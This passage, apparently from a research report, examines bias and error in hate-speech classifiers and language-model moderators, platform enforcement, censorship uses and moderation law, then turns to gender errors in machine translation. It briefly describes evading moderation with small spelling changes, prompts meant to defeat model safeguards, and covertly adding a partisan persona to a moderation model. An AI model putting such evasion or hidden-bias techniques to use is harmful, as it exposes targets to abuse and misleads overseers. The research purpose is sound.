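The 46.3 per cent figure probably rests on very few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the same data into training and test sets in the same way. Annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the African American English tweets in the test set toxic, which left only 49 labelled harmless. With so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent.

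The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. In the larger 2018 dataset, the classifier's false positive rate for *abusive* was 26.0 per cent for African American English and 4.5 per cent for white-aligned English. It made the opposite mistake more often for white-aligned English, passing as harmless 30.5 per cent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2 per cent of such tweets in African American English.

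### Telling annotators the dialect

These comparisons depend on the annotators' labels being correct, but the annotators may have misread the tweets. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking three separate groups of crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's estimated dialect and instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had instructions to consider the author's likely race.

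Workers in the first group answered yes 42.5 per cent of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The share was 33.1 per cent in the dialect group and 30.1 per cent in the race group. On a scale where *no* is 0, *maybe* is 0.5 and *yes* is 1, the average rating was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. When workers rated whether they found the tweets offensive themselves, only the race group's average was significantly lower than the first group's, at 0.25 compared with 0.33.

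The tweets were the same in every condition, so the extra information must have changed how workers read them. It is less clear whether the information made their ratings more accurate. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not compare their answers with those of dialect speakers. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. If a note about dialect led annotators to excuse real abuse, the result would be too little moderation instead of too much.

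Annotators' beliefs can lead a classifier both to miss hate speech and to flag harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by Sap in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If a developer lowered the threshold of a classifier trained on such labels to catch more anti-Black posts, it would also remove more posts in African American English.

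### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling a large dataset is slow and expensive, so Xia and colleagues tried to repair the classifier instead. Their method, adversarial training, uses three connected programs. An encoder converts each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in African American English.

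Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the adversary gets better at guessing the dialect. In the second, the encoder and classifier change so as to minimise

α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (penalty when the adversary's guess differs from 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary cannot identify the dialect. The ideal encoder would produce numbers that indicate whether a tweet is abusive but not which dialect it is in. Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05 after finding that larger values lowered accuracy on new tweets and values near zero lowered it everywhere.

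On the 2018 dataset, the false positive rate for offensive language in African American English fell from 20.9 to 17.7 per cent, which removes roughly one wrong flag in six. Overall accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 per cent. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for African American English, so we can't tell how much the gap with other varieties narrowed.

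The method failed on the 2017 dataset, where the false positive rate rose from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent and accuracy fell by about a point. Xia and colleagues suspect that the 49 harmless test tweets were too few to measure an improvement. But the classifier also did slightly worse on a separate sample of 20,000 tweets in African American English, all assumed to be harmless, so the small test set cannot be the whole explanation. When 97 per cent of the tweets in a dialect are labelled toxic, the training data contain hardly any examples from which a classifier could learn to distinguish the dialect from toxicity.

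Even where adversarial training worked, the encoder's output still contained a good deal of information about dialect. With longer training, the classifier's accuracy in detecting abuse dropped sharply. The method also leaves the labels unchanged, so a harmless tweet that annotators called offensive still counts as offensive when the classifier is tested.

### Two recent tests that seem to disagree

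In 2025, Shen and colleagues published HateBench, which tests detectors on texts written by language models. They gave six models prompts such as "Say something positive about" or "Say something toxic about", followed by the name of one of 34 groups. They sometimes added instructions meant to defeat the models' safeguards. People then labelled the texts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the study and adds a new set of texts generated by nine models.

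Perspective did fairly well on the original set as a whole, with an F1 of 0.82. But Becker and colleagues report that among texts about gay people, it flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly, a precision of 15 per cent. One of the wrongly flagged texts begins "Gay people are awesome". This looks like the same error that Dixon and colleagues found eight years earlier.

The numbers are hard to interpret, however. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1, and they blame those thresholds for the problem because it did not appear when they ran the same analysis on the original study's results. The paper also does not explain how Perspective could have flagged 595 texts about gay people, when the new set has only 314 and the original has about 7,800 texts in total, or roughly 230 per group. The result is a reason to look for the problem, but 15 per cent is not a reliable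 estimate of Perspective's precision.

Wang and Song found much smaller differences in over-flagging. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group, Wang and Song calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

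Any excess must come from the name of the group, since the rest of the sentence is the same.

Without this control, the model GLM-5.3-Flash seemed strongly biased. It wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. But 8 of those 13 wrong flags were for reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests for only some groups. On the shared templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, an excess of 3.6 percentage points remained, but this is only three or four sentences out of 96.

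The two studies may not conflict. HateBench's texts vary from group to group, so a detector's errors can come from the rest of the text as well as from the group's name. For example, the text that begins "Gay people are awesome" goes on to say that being straight "sucks". The studies also tested different systems. Becker and colleagues had to choose a threshold for Perspective, an older classifier that produces a score, whereas Wang and Song asked newer language models for a verdict. Running Perspective on the 421 templates at several thresholds would help settle the matter, but the service closes at the end of December 2026.

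Controlling for the sentence helps find the cause of an error, but it can understate the harm. If a filter removes a gay man's post because he called himself queer, he has lost the post even if the filter would have treated a similar sentence about Muslims just as badly, or if no such sentence exists.

### Missed attacks on women

On the shared templates, two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 Preview also missed more attacks on immigrants, by 2.9 points. In 2021, HateCheck reported that older classifiers had a similar weakness in detecting hate against women.

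The models' explanations suggest that they miss some attacks on women because they classify them as personal. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed an attack on women. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so this is weaker evidence than the error rates. It's debatable whether either sentence is hate speech, because both could well be aimed at one person, but that ambiguity doesn't explain why Hy4 treated them differently.

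HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the instructions did not clearly help women. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed some attacks that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. An operator who writes a definition to make a model more consistent could therefore remove protection from a group by leaving it out.

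All four models came from Chinese developers, and HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other models and for real posts.

People who want to spread hate can also disguise it. Becker and colleagues used a program to make small spelling changes to hateful texts that OpenAI's moderation model had detected. About two-thirds of the altered texts escaped detection, and in a small manual check, most of those that escaped were still as hateful as before. Spelling variations that readers hardly notice may help determined abusers more than they help someone who writes in an unfamiliar dialect.

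### Quotations, rebuttals and other languages

Language models don't reliably recognise when someone repeats a hateful phrase only to object to it. In Wang and Song's test, one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. In some cases the model flagged the sentence even though its explanation mentioned the quotation. These errors were spread evenly across the groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed them.

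Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, found that models made similar mistakes when classifying real tweets. They tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17 per cent of which annotators had labelled antisemitic. The models mislabelled quotations, news reports and critical opinions, and flagged a misspelling of "likes" because it resembled a slur. Giving the models a longer policy with examples did not always improve the results. Instructions to check for sarcasm, quotation and the author's purpose were more effective. With them, the best model reached an F1 of 0.66, which still leaves many mistakes.

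Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell harmful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. They argue that over-moderation and under-moderation both occur because systems classify messages by their words instead of by what the messages do. Their results support the claim that current systems rely on words, but they did not test whether a system designed to judge what a message does would perform more equally across these languages.

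### Different models, different verdicts

A platform's choice of model can affect whether a post stays up. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and ran them through seven moderation systems. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with a group, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to action, and the rest were positive or neutral. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

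This range exaggerates the disagreement because the scores do not all mean the same thing. Perspective scored toxicity, while Claude and GPT-4o rated hate speech on a scale given in the instructions. Two systems with different average scores could make identical decisions if their operators chose suitable thresholds.

Some disagreements about particular groups would remain even if one system were made stricter overall. For hateful sentences about Christians, OpenAI's moderation service gave an average score of 0.814 and DeepSeek V3 gave 0.711. For the same sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service gave 0.417 and DeepSeek gave 0.646. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. Religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" generally isn't, so a system designed to detect hate speech should score the two differently, while there is less reason for a system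 designed to detect toxicity to do so. Consistent with this, the seven systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and interest groups.

The same model can also classify posts differently depending on its instructions. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, told six open models to adopt invented personas that had given extreme answers to a political questionnaire. Overall accuracy barely changed. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 80.8 per cent without a persona and averaged 81.3 per cent with one. But the share of posts that this model classified as hateful ranged from 28.2 to 32.5 per cent, depending on the persona's politics.

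The effect was stronger on 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 70 per cent of the attacks on liberals when it had a left-wing persona and 51 per cent when it had a right-wing one. For attacks on right-wingers, it flagged 63 per cent with the left-wing persona and 76 per cent with the right-wing one. Qwen2.5-32B also flagged more of the attacks on its persona's own side, whereas the smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more attacks on both sides when it had a left-wing persona.

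Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, and few platforms would openly ask a moderation model to adopt a partisan one. But someone could secretly add such an instruction to favour one side, and a routine accuracy test might not reveal it. Comparing how the model classifies equally hostile posts about opposing parties would be more likely to reveal the bias.

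## Hate-speech classifiers in platform moderation and state censorship

A hate-speech classifier only produces a score or a label, and its operator decides how to act on it. A platform might send a high-scoring post to a moderator, show it to fewer people, delete it, penalise the account or contact the police, while a government can use the same kind of score to find its critics.

### What a platform can do with a score

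If 100 posts each have a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80 are hateful and 20 are harmless. The operator's choice determines what happens to the people who wrote the harmless ones.

| Action | Effect on the authors of the 20 harmless posts |
|---|---|
| Human review | None, if the moderator judges the post correctly |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post, and the author may never find out |
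| Removal | The post disappears, and the author may be able to appeal |
| Account penalty | The author may also lose features, or readers for later posts |
| Report to police | Officers receive the name of someone who did nothing wrong |

Reporting even the 80 hateful posts to the police may be unjustified, because much hateful speech is legal in many countries. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but a high hate score is weak evidence of such a crime.

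Reduced reach is the easiest moderation action to overlook. Under its distribution guidelines, Meta reduces the reach of comments that it predicts people are likely to hide or report. An unpopular opinion could therefore lose reach even if it breaks no rule.

After a post has been flagged, language models can also summarise long threads for moderators and draft explanations for users, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*.

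An appeal is of little use if the platform decides it with the same software it used to remove the post. Khaled Mansour, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described a case in which Meta removed a post and rejected the user's appeal without human review. According to Quartz, both decisions relied on a classifier score. The case concerned violent content after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, but the same thing could happen with hate speech.

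### A day of tweets, five months later

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what a platform did about hate speech. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X. In each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. They did the same for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, for a total of 540,000 tweets.

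Three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. On average across the eight languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

Five months later, 20.4 per cent of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples had disappeared. Twitter removed at most that share, because users may have deleted some themselves. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6 per cent of them. Among scam tweets, 56 per cent had disappeared, as had 50 per cent of tweets with adult content. Of the 60 hateful tweets that threatened or called for violence, 48 were still online.

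Tonneau and colleagues conclude that Twitter removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets. Hatefulness raised the chance of removal by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on which other differences they controlled for. The increase was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content.

Twitter suspended 8.4 per cent of users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2 per cent of those who had not, which seems to support this, but the pattern differed between languages. In Arabic and Turkish, it suspended users who had not posted hate at more than twice the rate of those who had, perhaps because it was removing spam accounts. In the other six languages combined, it suspended 9.0 per cent of users who had posted hate and 4.9 per cent of the rest. This comparison is crude and based on only 43 suspended users who had posted hate, but it suggests that Twitter acted against hate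 more than the overall figures indicate, although most hateful tweets stayed up.

Musk's takeover makes it harder to tell who was responsible. The researchers mainly blame the previous management, since its moderators had about a month to act before the sale. The researchers checked the tweets only once, in February 2023, so they cannot tell when each one disappeared.

### Why automatic removal works badly

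Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could have done better. For each language, they evaluated up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers, Perspective API's score for attacks on identity, and GPT-5.1, a language model released after the tweets were posted.

Perspective API was the best at ranking hateful tweets above other tweets in all eight languages. The table gives its average precision, which measures ranking quality and is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of tweets that are hateful, which is 0.006 in French.

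| Language | Tweets that were hateful | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision of the best classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |

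No threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall. On average, half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. In 100,000 tweets with the average rate of hate, that group would contain 3,200 tweets, about 145 of them hateful. Automatically removing all 3,200 would delete about 21 other tweets for every hateful one and still leave up half the hateful tweets.

Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were the largest source of errors, making up 38 per cent of the tweets with the highest scores. Other misclassified tweets quoted hate speech or depended on context.

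GPT-5.1 also found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many that were not hateful. This may be partly because its instructions defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. A narrower definition, or one of the stronger models released since, might produce fewer false flags.

### What more moderators could achieve

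A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete tweets can still help moderators decide what to read first. In the example above, they could find half the hateful tweets by reading 3,200 instead of 100,000.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. It ranked tweets by

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares within ten minutes. They assumed that a moderator worked eight hours a day and read 100 tweets an hour, and that three moderators read each tweet. Each moderator therefore added 100 × 8 / 3, or about 267, reviewed tweets a day.

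With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. It would have reduced engagement meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Preventing 80 per cent in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators and cost 7.9 per cent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. English alone would cost 1.3 per cent of revenue, and German about $21 million. If each tweet were read by one moderator instead of three, all these costs would fall by two-thirds.

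Prioritising popular tweets makes a large difference because two-thirds of hateful tweets attracted no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11 per cent attracted 80 per cent of the engagement. Having moderators review 80 per cent of all hateful tweets, regardless of popularity, would cost 16.6 per cent of revenue.

These estimates may be optimistic for two reasons. First, the simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although it has already happened when the tweets are ranked. The results therefore apply to later readers only if later engagement follows a similar pattern. Second, the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, whereas the study's annotators agreed only moderately (0.50, where 1 is perfect). The simulation also does not estimate how many acceptable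 tweets moderators would remove by mistake.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

A platform can also moderate two languages unequally because it has a classifier for only one of them. After the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its moderation. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

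BSR's report, published in September 2022, found that Meta's systems detected possible violations far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. It also found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules, though it made both kinds of mistake in both languages.

Suppose users write 1,000 hostile posts in Arabic and 1,000 in Hebrew. A classifier catches 800 of the hostile Arabic posts but also wrongly flags 400 harmless ones. In Hebrew, moderators rely on complaints and find only 200 hostile posts. Arabic speakers lose 400 harmless posts that a Hebrew speaker could have kept, while 800 hostile Hebrew posts stay up, many of which may attack Arabic speakers. Israelis therefore get more protection from hostile posts in Arabic than Palestinians get from those in Hebrew.

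The missing classifier was one of several causes. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis, and may have sent Arabic posts to moderators who didn't know the dialect. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on such moderators' decisions. Meta's rules also forbade praise of organisations that the United States lists as terrorist. Since Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break this rule when discussing politics, and the penalties for breaking it were especially severe.

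Wrong removals also left users with "false" strikes, which reduced how many people saw their later posts and stayed in place unless the users appealed. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it had reduced the visibility of their posts.

BSR found no intentional bias, but several instances of what it called unintentional bias. It published no error rates because Meta's data was not good enough for detailed disclosure, and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. The review is good evidence about the causes of unequal treatment, but it does not show how large the difference was.

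### What Meta changed

Meta (2022) committed to implementing ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it would study six, and declined one. Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier, but warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training them requires so much text.

According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after war began on 7 October 2023 that it was not using the new classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. That November, The Intercept (2023) reported that Facebook had approved advertisements calling for violence against Palestinians, which the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh had submitted as a test. It is unclear whether Facebook uses the classifier to screen advertisements, so the approvals may not have been classifier errors.

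Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal (2023), says that Meta also began acting on comments in the region that its software rated at least 40 per cent likely to be offensive, down from 80 per cent. The company later lowered the threshold to 25 per cent for Palestinians. A Meta spokesperson said this was because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

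That alone does not justify a lower threshold. A calibrated score already reflects how common violations are, so Palestinians' comments would have scored higher on average, and Meta would have removed more of them even with the threshold at 40 per cent. At a threshold of 25 per cent, three-quarters of the comments that only just reach it are harmless. Lowering the threshold would make sense if missed violations were especially dangerous there, or if the software scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. But if the software misread the dialect, as BSR suspected, a lower threshold would also remove more harmless comments.

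Later changes addressed some of BSR's other criticisms. Meta (2024) reported that it had narrowed its ban on "praise" to "glorification", allowed more discussion of listed organisations in contexts such as elections and peace agreements, and stopped issuing strikes for some unclear references. It had also increased its Hebrew moderation resources after the October attack. In November 2024, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

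Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already following before the review. It has dropped plans to measure hate speech separately by targeted group, such as Jews or Muslims. Neither this update nor the 2024 one gives error rates for Arabic or Hebrew, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta now treats the two languages more equally.

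ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (October 2024), a joint letter from 12 organisations, accused Meta of still removing too much Palestine-related content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. According to a Guardian report on internal documents, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways of checking accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking auditors. Under the same documents, moderators were to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allow "boycott Arab stores", a distinction that a classifier would reproduce if it applied the rules perfectly.

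Meta now relies more on language models. One of its officials told Jewish Insider (2026) that these models can analyse context on their own. The change could help in Hebrew, where a lack of data held back the classifier. It may help less in Arabic, given the near-chance results that Sabadin and colleagues reported for open systems. But the three researchers did not test Meta's models, and two of them work for Tuteliq, an online safety company.

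### A censor needs only different labels

If annotators mark complaints about the police instead of attacks on minorities, the same training process produces a classifier that detects complaints about the police. A language model can be switched to the new target without retraining, by giving it a new written policy.

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts that a language model was meant to evaluate for censorship. One was a business owner's complaint that local police were extorting money from entrepreneurs. Others covered military movements, exercises and weapons. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset included instructions for the model to sort texts into 38 categories, from culture and sports to politically controversial subjects.

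The dataset contained both the texts and the instructions, so someone had clearly gone well beyond discussing the idea. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch it was "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models in this way. The dataset is evidence of intent and development, but its exact origin is unknown, and it does not show that anyone deleted a post or questioned its author because of the model's output. The categories for culture and sports suggest that the system may also have served to monitor public opinion more generally.

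OpenAI's threat reports, described earlier, are also mainly evidence of intent, because the company could not confirm that anyone had deployed the planned monitoring tools.

The security company SentinelOne analysed more than 7,000 lines of leaked work logs and code from TopSec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, and concluded that TopSec was "likely enabling content moderation for internet censorship purposes" (Washington Times, 2025). Work logs are better evidence of deployment than a sales pitch, but these concern online censorship in general and do not establish that TopSec used language models for it.

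A censor may also need less accuracy than a platform. Tonneau and colleagues' best classifiers were too imprecise for automatic removal but good enough to rank posts for moderators to review. If a classifier ranked political complaints equally well, officials could find half of them by reading about 3 per cent of posts. They might also not mind removing many harmless posts. When the classifier correctly identifies the business owner's complaint, it exposes him to punishment.

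A government can also ask a platform to remove posts under the platform's own rules, without building a classifier or obtaining a court order. BSR recommended that Meta publish how many such requests it receives, including from Israel's State Attorney's Office. Meta agreed in 2022, but in December 2025 it was still developing a way to count them.

### Should the law require removal?

Supporters of legal duties point out that platforms often leave hate speech up when nobody makes them act. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which found that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta failed to respond adequately to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms have a financial reason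 to hire too few moderators, because moderators cost money, divisive posts attract engagement, and platforms bear little of the harm.

Opponents worry that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe, and the threshold formula from earlier shows why. Suppose a wrong removal and a missed hateful post each cost a platform 1 unit, so that it removes posts that score at least 0.5. If the law adds an expected fine of 9 units for each missed post, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. The platform would then remove even a post with a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a duty to remove clearly illegal hate speech within 24 hours, partly because it would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts.

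BSR's review gives some support to this concern. It attributes Meta's higher detection rates in Arabic partly to policies that incorporate US counterterrorism law. It also notes that Palestinians faced severe penalties under those policies, even when Meta applied them wrongly. But that law concerns terrorism, and Meta may have interpreted it more strictly than necessary.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to remove clearly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Yet Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful tweets no more often in German than in languages without such a law. They suggest that this may be because the fines were for failures in reporting and procedure rather than failures to remove content.

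The German result suggests that a law requiring platforms to remove posts may in practice protect few targets and cause little over-removal. It doesn't settle the dispute, because it is based on 74 hateful tweets, many of which may never have prompted a complaint, and hateful tweets are not always illegal. Twitter could also block a tweet only in Germany, which the study would not have counted as a removal.

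Tonneau and colleagues argue that the maximum fines are already high enough to make better moderation the rational choice. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, while preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hate in English would cost 1.3 per cent. On those figures alone, however, moderation pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of a maximum fine that year by at least 13 percentage points. Meta is also challenging in court how regulators calculate penalties under the Act.

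Requiring platforms to employ enough competent moderators in each language would probably do more good than penalizing them for each missed post. It would address the shortage that both BSR and Tonneau et al. identified, and platforms could not comply simply by lowering a classifier's threshold.

### Explanations and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has largely replaced the German law, sets no fixed deadline for removing hate speech and prohibits a general duty to monitor users. A platform can be liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including the spread of illegal content and threats to free expression.

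The Act makes it harder for platforms to use classifier scores in secret. A platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account must generally tell the user why, and whether it used automated tools. Users then have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not rely on automated tools alone to decide the complaint. An appeal decided entirely by a classifier, like the one Mansour described, would not meet this standard.

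Someone who reports an attack on themselves can use the same procedure if the platform refuses to remove it. Either side can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions are not binding. Only users in the EU have these rights, so they do not help someone in Gaza or Tel Aviv whose post is removed.

Platforms must also publish regular reports on their moderation, including how accurate their automated tools are. The largest must say how many moderators they have for each EU language. Tonneau and colleagues needed the staffing figures in X's report for their simulation, which showed how little X's moderators could achieve in Spanish and Portuguese.

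Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of global revenue. According to Tonneau and colleagues, the European Commission imposed the first one in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations. A separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when they wrote.

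## How machine translation works and where meaning is lost

Someone who relies on a machine translator usually can't read the original, unlike a moderator checking a flagged post. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Hausa sentence saying that it is raining torrentially this rainy season. GPT-5.4 Mini translated it as "This rainy season, the rain falls in patches." An aid worker planning for floods who knew no Hausa would have no reason to doubt the translation.

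### From one sentence to another

A translation system first splits the source text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. The Turkish *almayın*, "don't take", might become *al*, *ma* and *yın*. The fragment *ma* makes the verb negative, and without it *alın* means "take". Developers usually build the list of tokens from the most frequent character sequences in their data. Words in languages that are common in the data therefore tend to stay whole, while words in other languages break into many short pieces that carry little meaning.

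The system then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts it according to the surrounding tokens. Most current systems do this with a mechanism called attention:

new vector of token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

For each token, the system computes a query *q* and a key *k*, both of length *d*, and a value *v*. If the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, the weight *aᵢⱼ* is large and more of token *j*'s value goes into token *i*'s new vector. In *Kız kardeşim hastanede çalışıyor. O bir doktor* ("My sister works at the hospital. She is a doctor."), a large weight between *O* and the words for "my sister" carries over the information that the doctor is a woman. A system that translates one sentence at a time doesn't have this information when it translates the second sentence.

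After many rounds of attention, the system writes the translation token by token, using the probabilities described in the first section. Some systems have one part for the source text and another for the translation. A large language model instead processes the instructions, the source and the translation so far as a single sequence. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe systems of both kinds that they built at Meta.

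The simplest way to choose each token is to take the most probable one. Newer systems may produce several complete translations and choose between them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model generate a series of candidates, prompting it for refinements. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best. Voting helps only if the judging models detect the errors, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that a model may miss an error for the same reason it would have made one.

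These probabilities depend partly on the words already written, so "patches" is fairly likely after "the rain falls in", whatever the Hausa sentence meant. Developers have vast amounts of English text from which a system can learn such continuations, but little Hausa text. The system's English can therefore be just as fluent when the translation is almost a guess.

Systems often mistranslate sentences they could have translated correctly. Zouhar and colleagues collected difficult examples and wrote rules for checking the translation of each one, for example that the Hausa translation must convey heavy rain. Language models passed all the rules on 7 per cent of the examples on average, but on 90 per cent when they were given the rules in advance. Some rules nearly give away the answer, so the 90 per cent figure overstates the models' ability. When the models wrote their own rules first, they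 passed on only 13 per cent, which suggests that they often fail to identify what is difficult about a sentence.

### When the translator has to supply a gender

Suppose a system translates *O bir doktor*, the first section's gender-neutral Turkish sentence, without any context, and gives "He is a doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "She is a doctor" 0.3, with the rest spread over other wordings. If it always picks the most probable translation, it will write "he" every time, even though it rates "he" only twice as probable as "she". If 40 of 100 doctors are women, it will misgender all 40. Choosing at random according to the probabilities would give a more balanced mix of pronouns but still misgender many individuals.

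A person translating the sentence could look for context or ask. Software can show both versions, and Google Translate had begun to do this in some cases by 2019, according to *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019). The paper's test, WinoMT, covers the opposite direction, from English into eight languages with grammatical gender. Most of its 3,888 English sentences indicate the person's gender with a pronoun, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." A program finds the translation of "doctor" and checks whether it is masculine or feminine.

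Google Translate got the gender right in 53 per cent of the sentences it translated into Spanish, 64 per cent in French and 38 per cent in Russian. The best result for any commercial system was Microsoft's 74 per cent in German. All the systems did better when the roles matched gender stereotypes. Describing the women as "pretty" and the men as "handsome" raised Google's Spanish score from 53 to 64 per cent, so one stereotype partly offset another. These errors are harder to excuse than the Turkish one, because the English sentences indicated the person's gender.

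In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much work gender errors in machine translation create. They gave 88 participants, most of them professional translators, English sentences that Google Translate had put into Italian, Spanish or German. Some participants corrected the output to refer to women, and others corrected the same output to refer to men. For 250 sentences, the feminine versions took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes, and the masculine versions 1 hour 8 minutes. The feminine versions also needed about three times as many edits.

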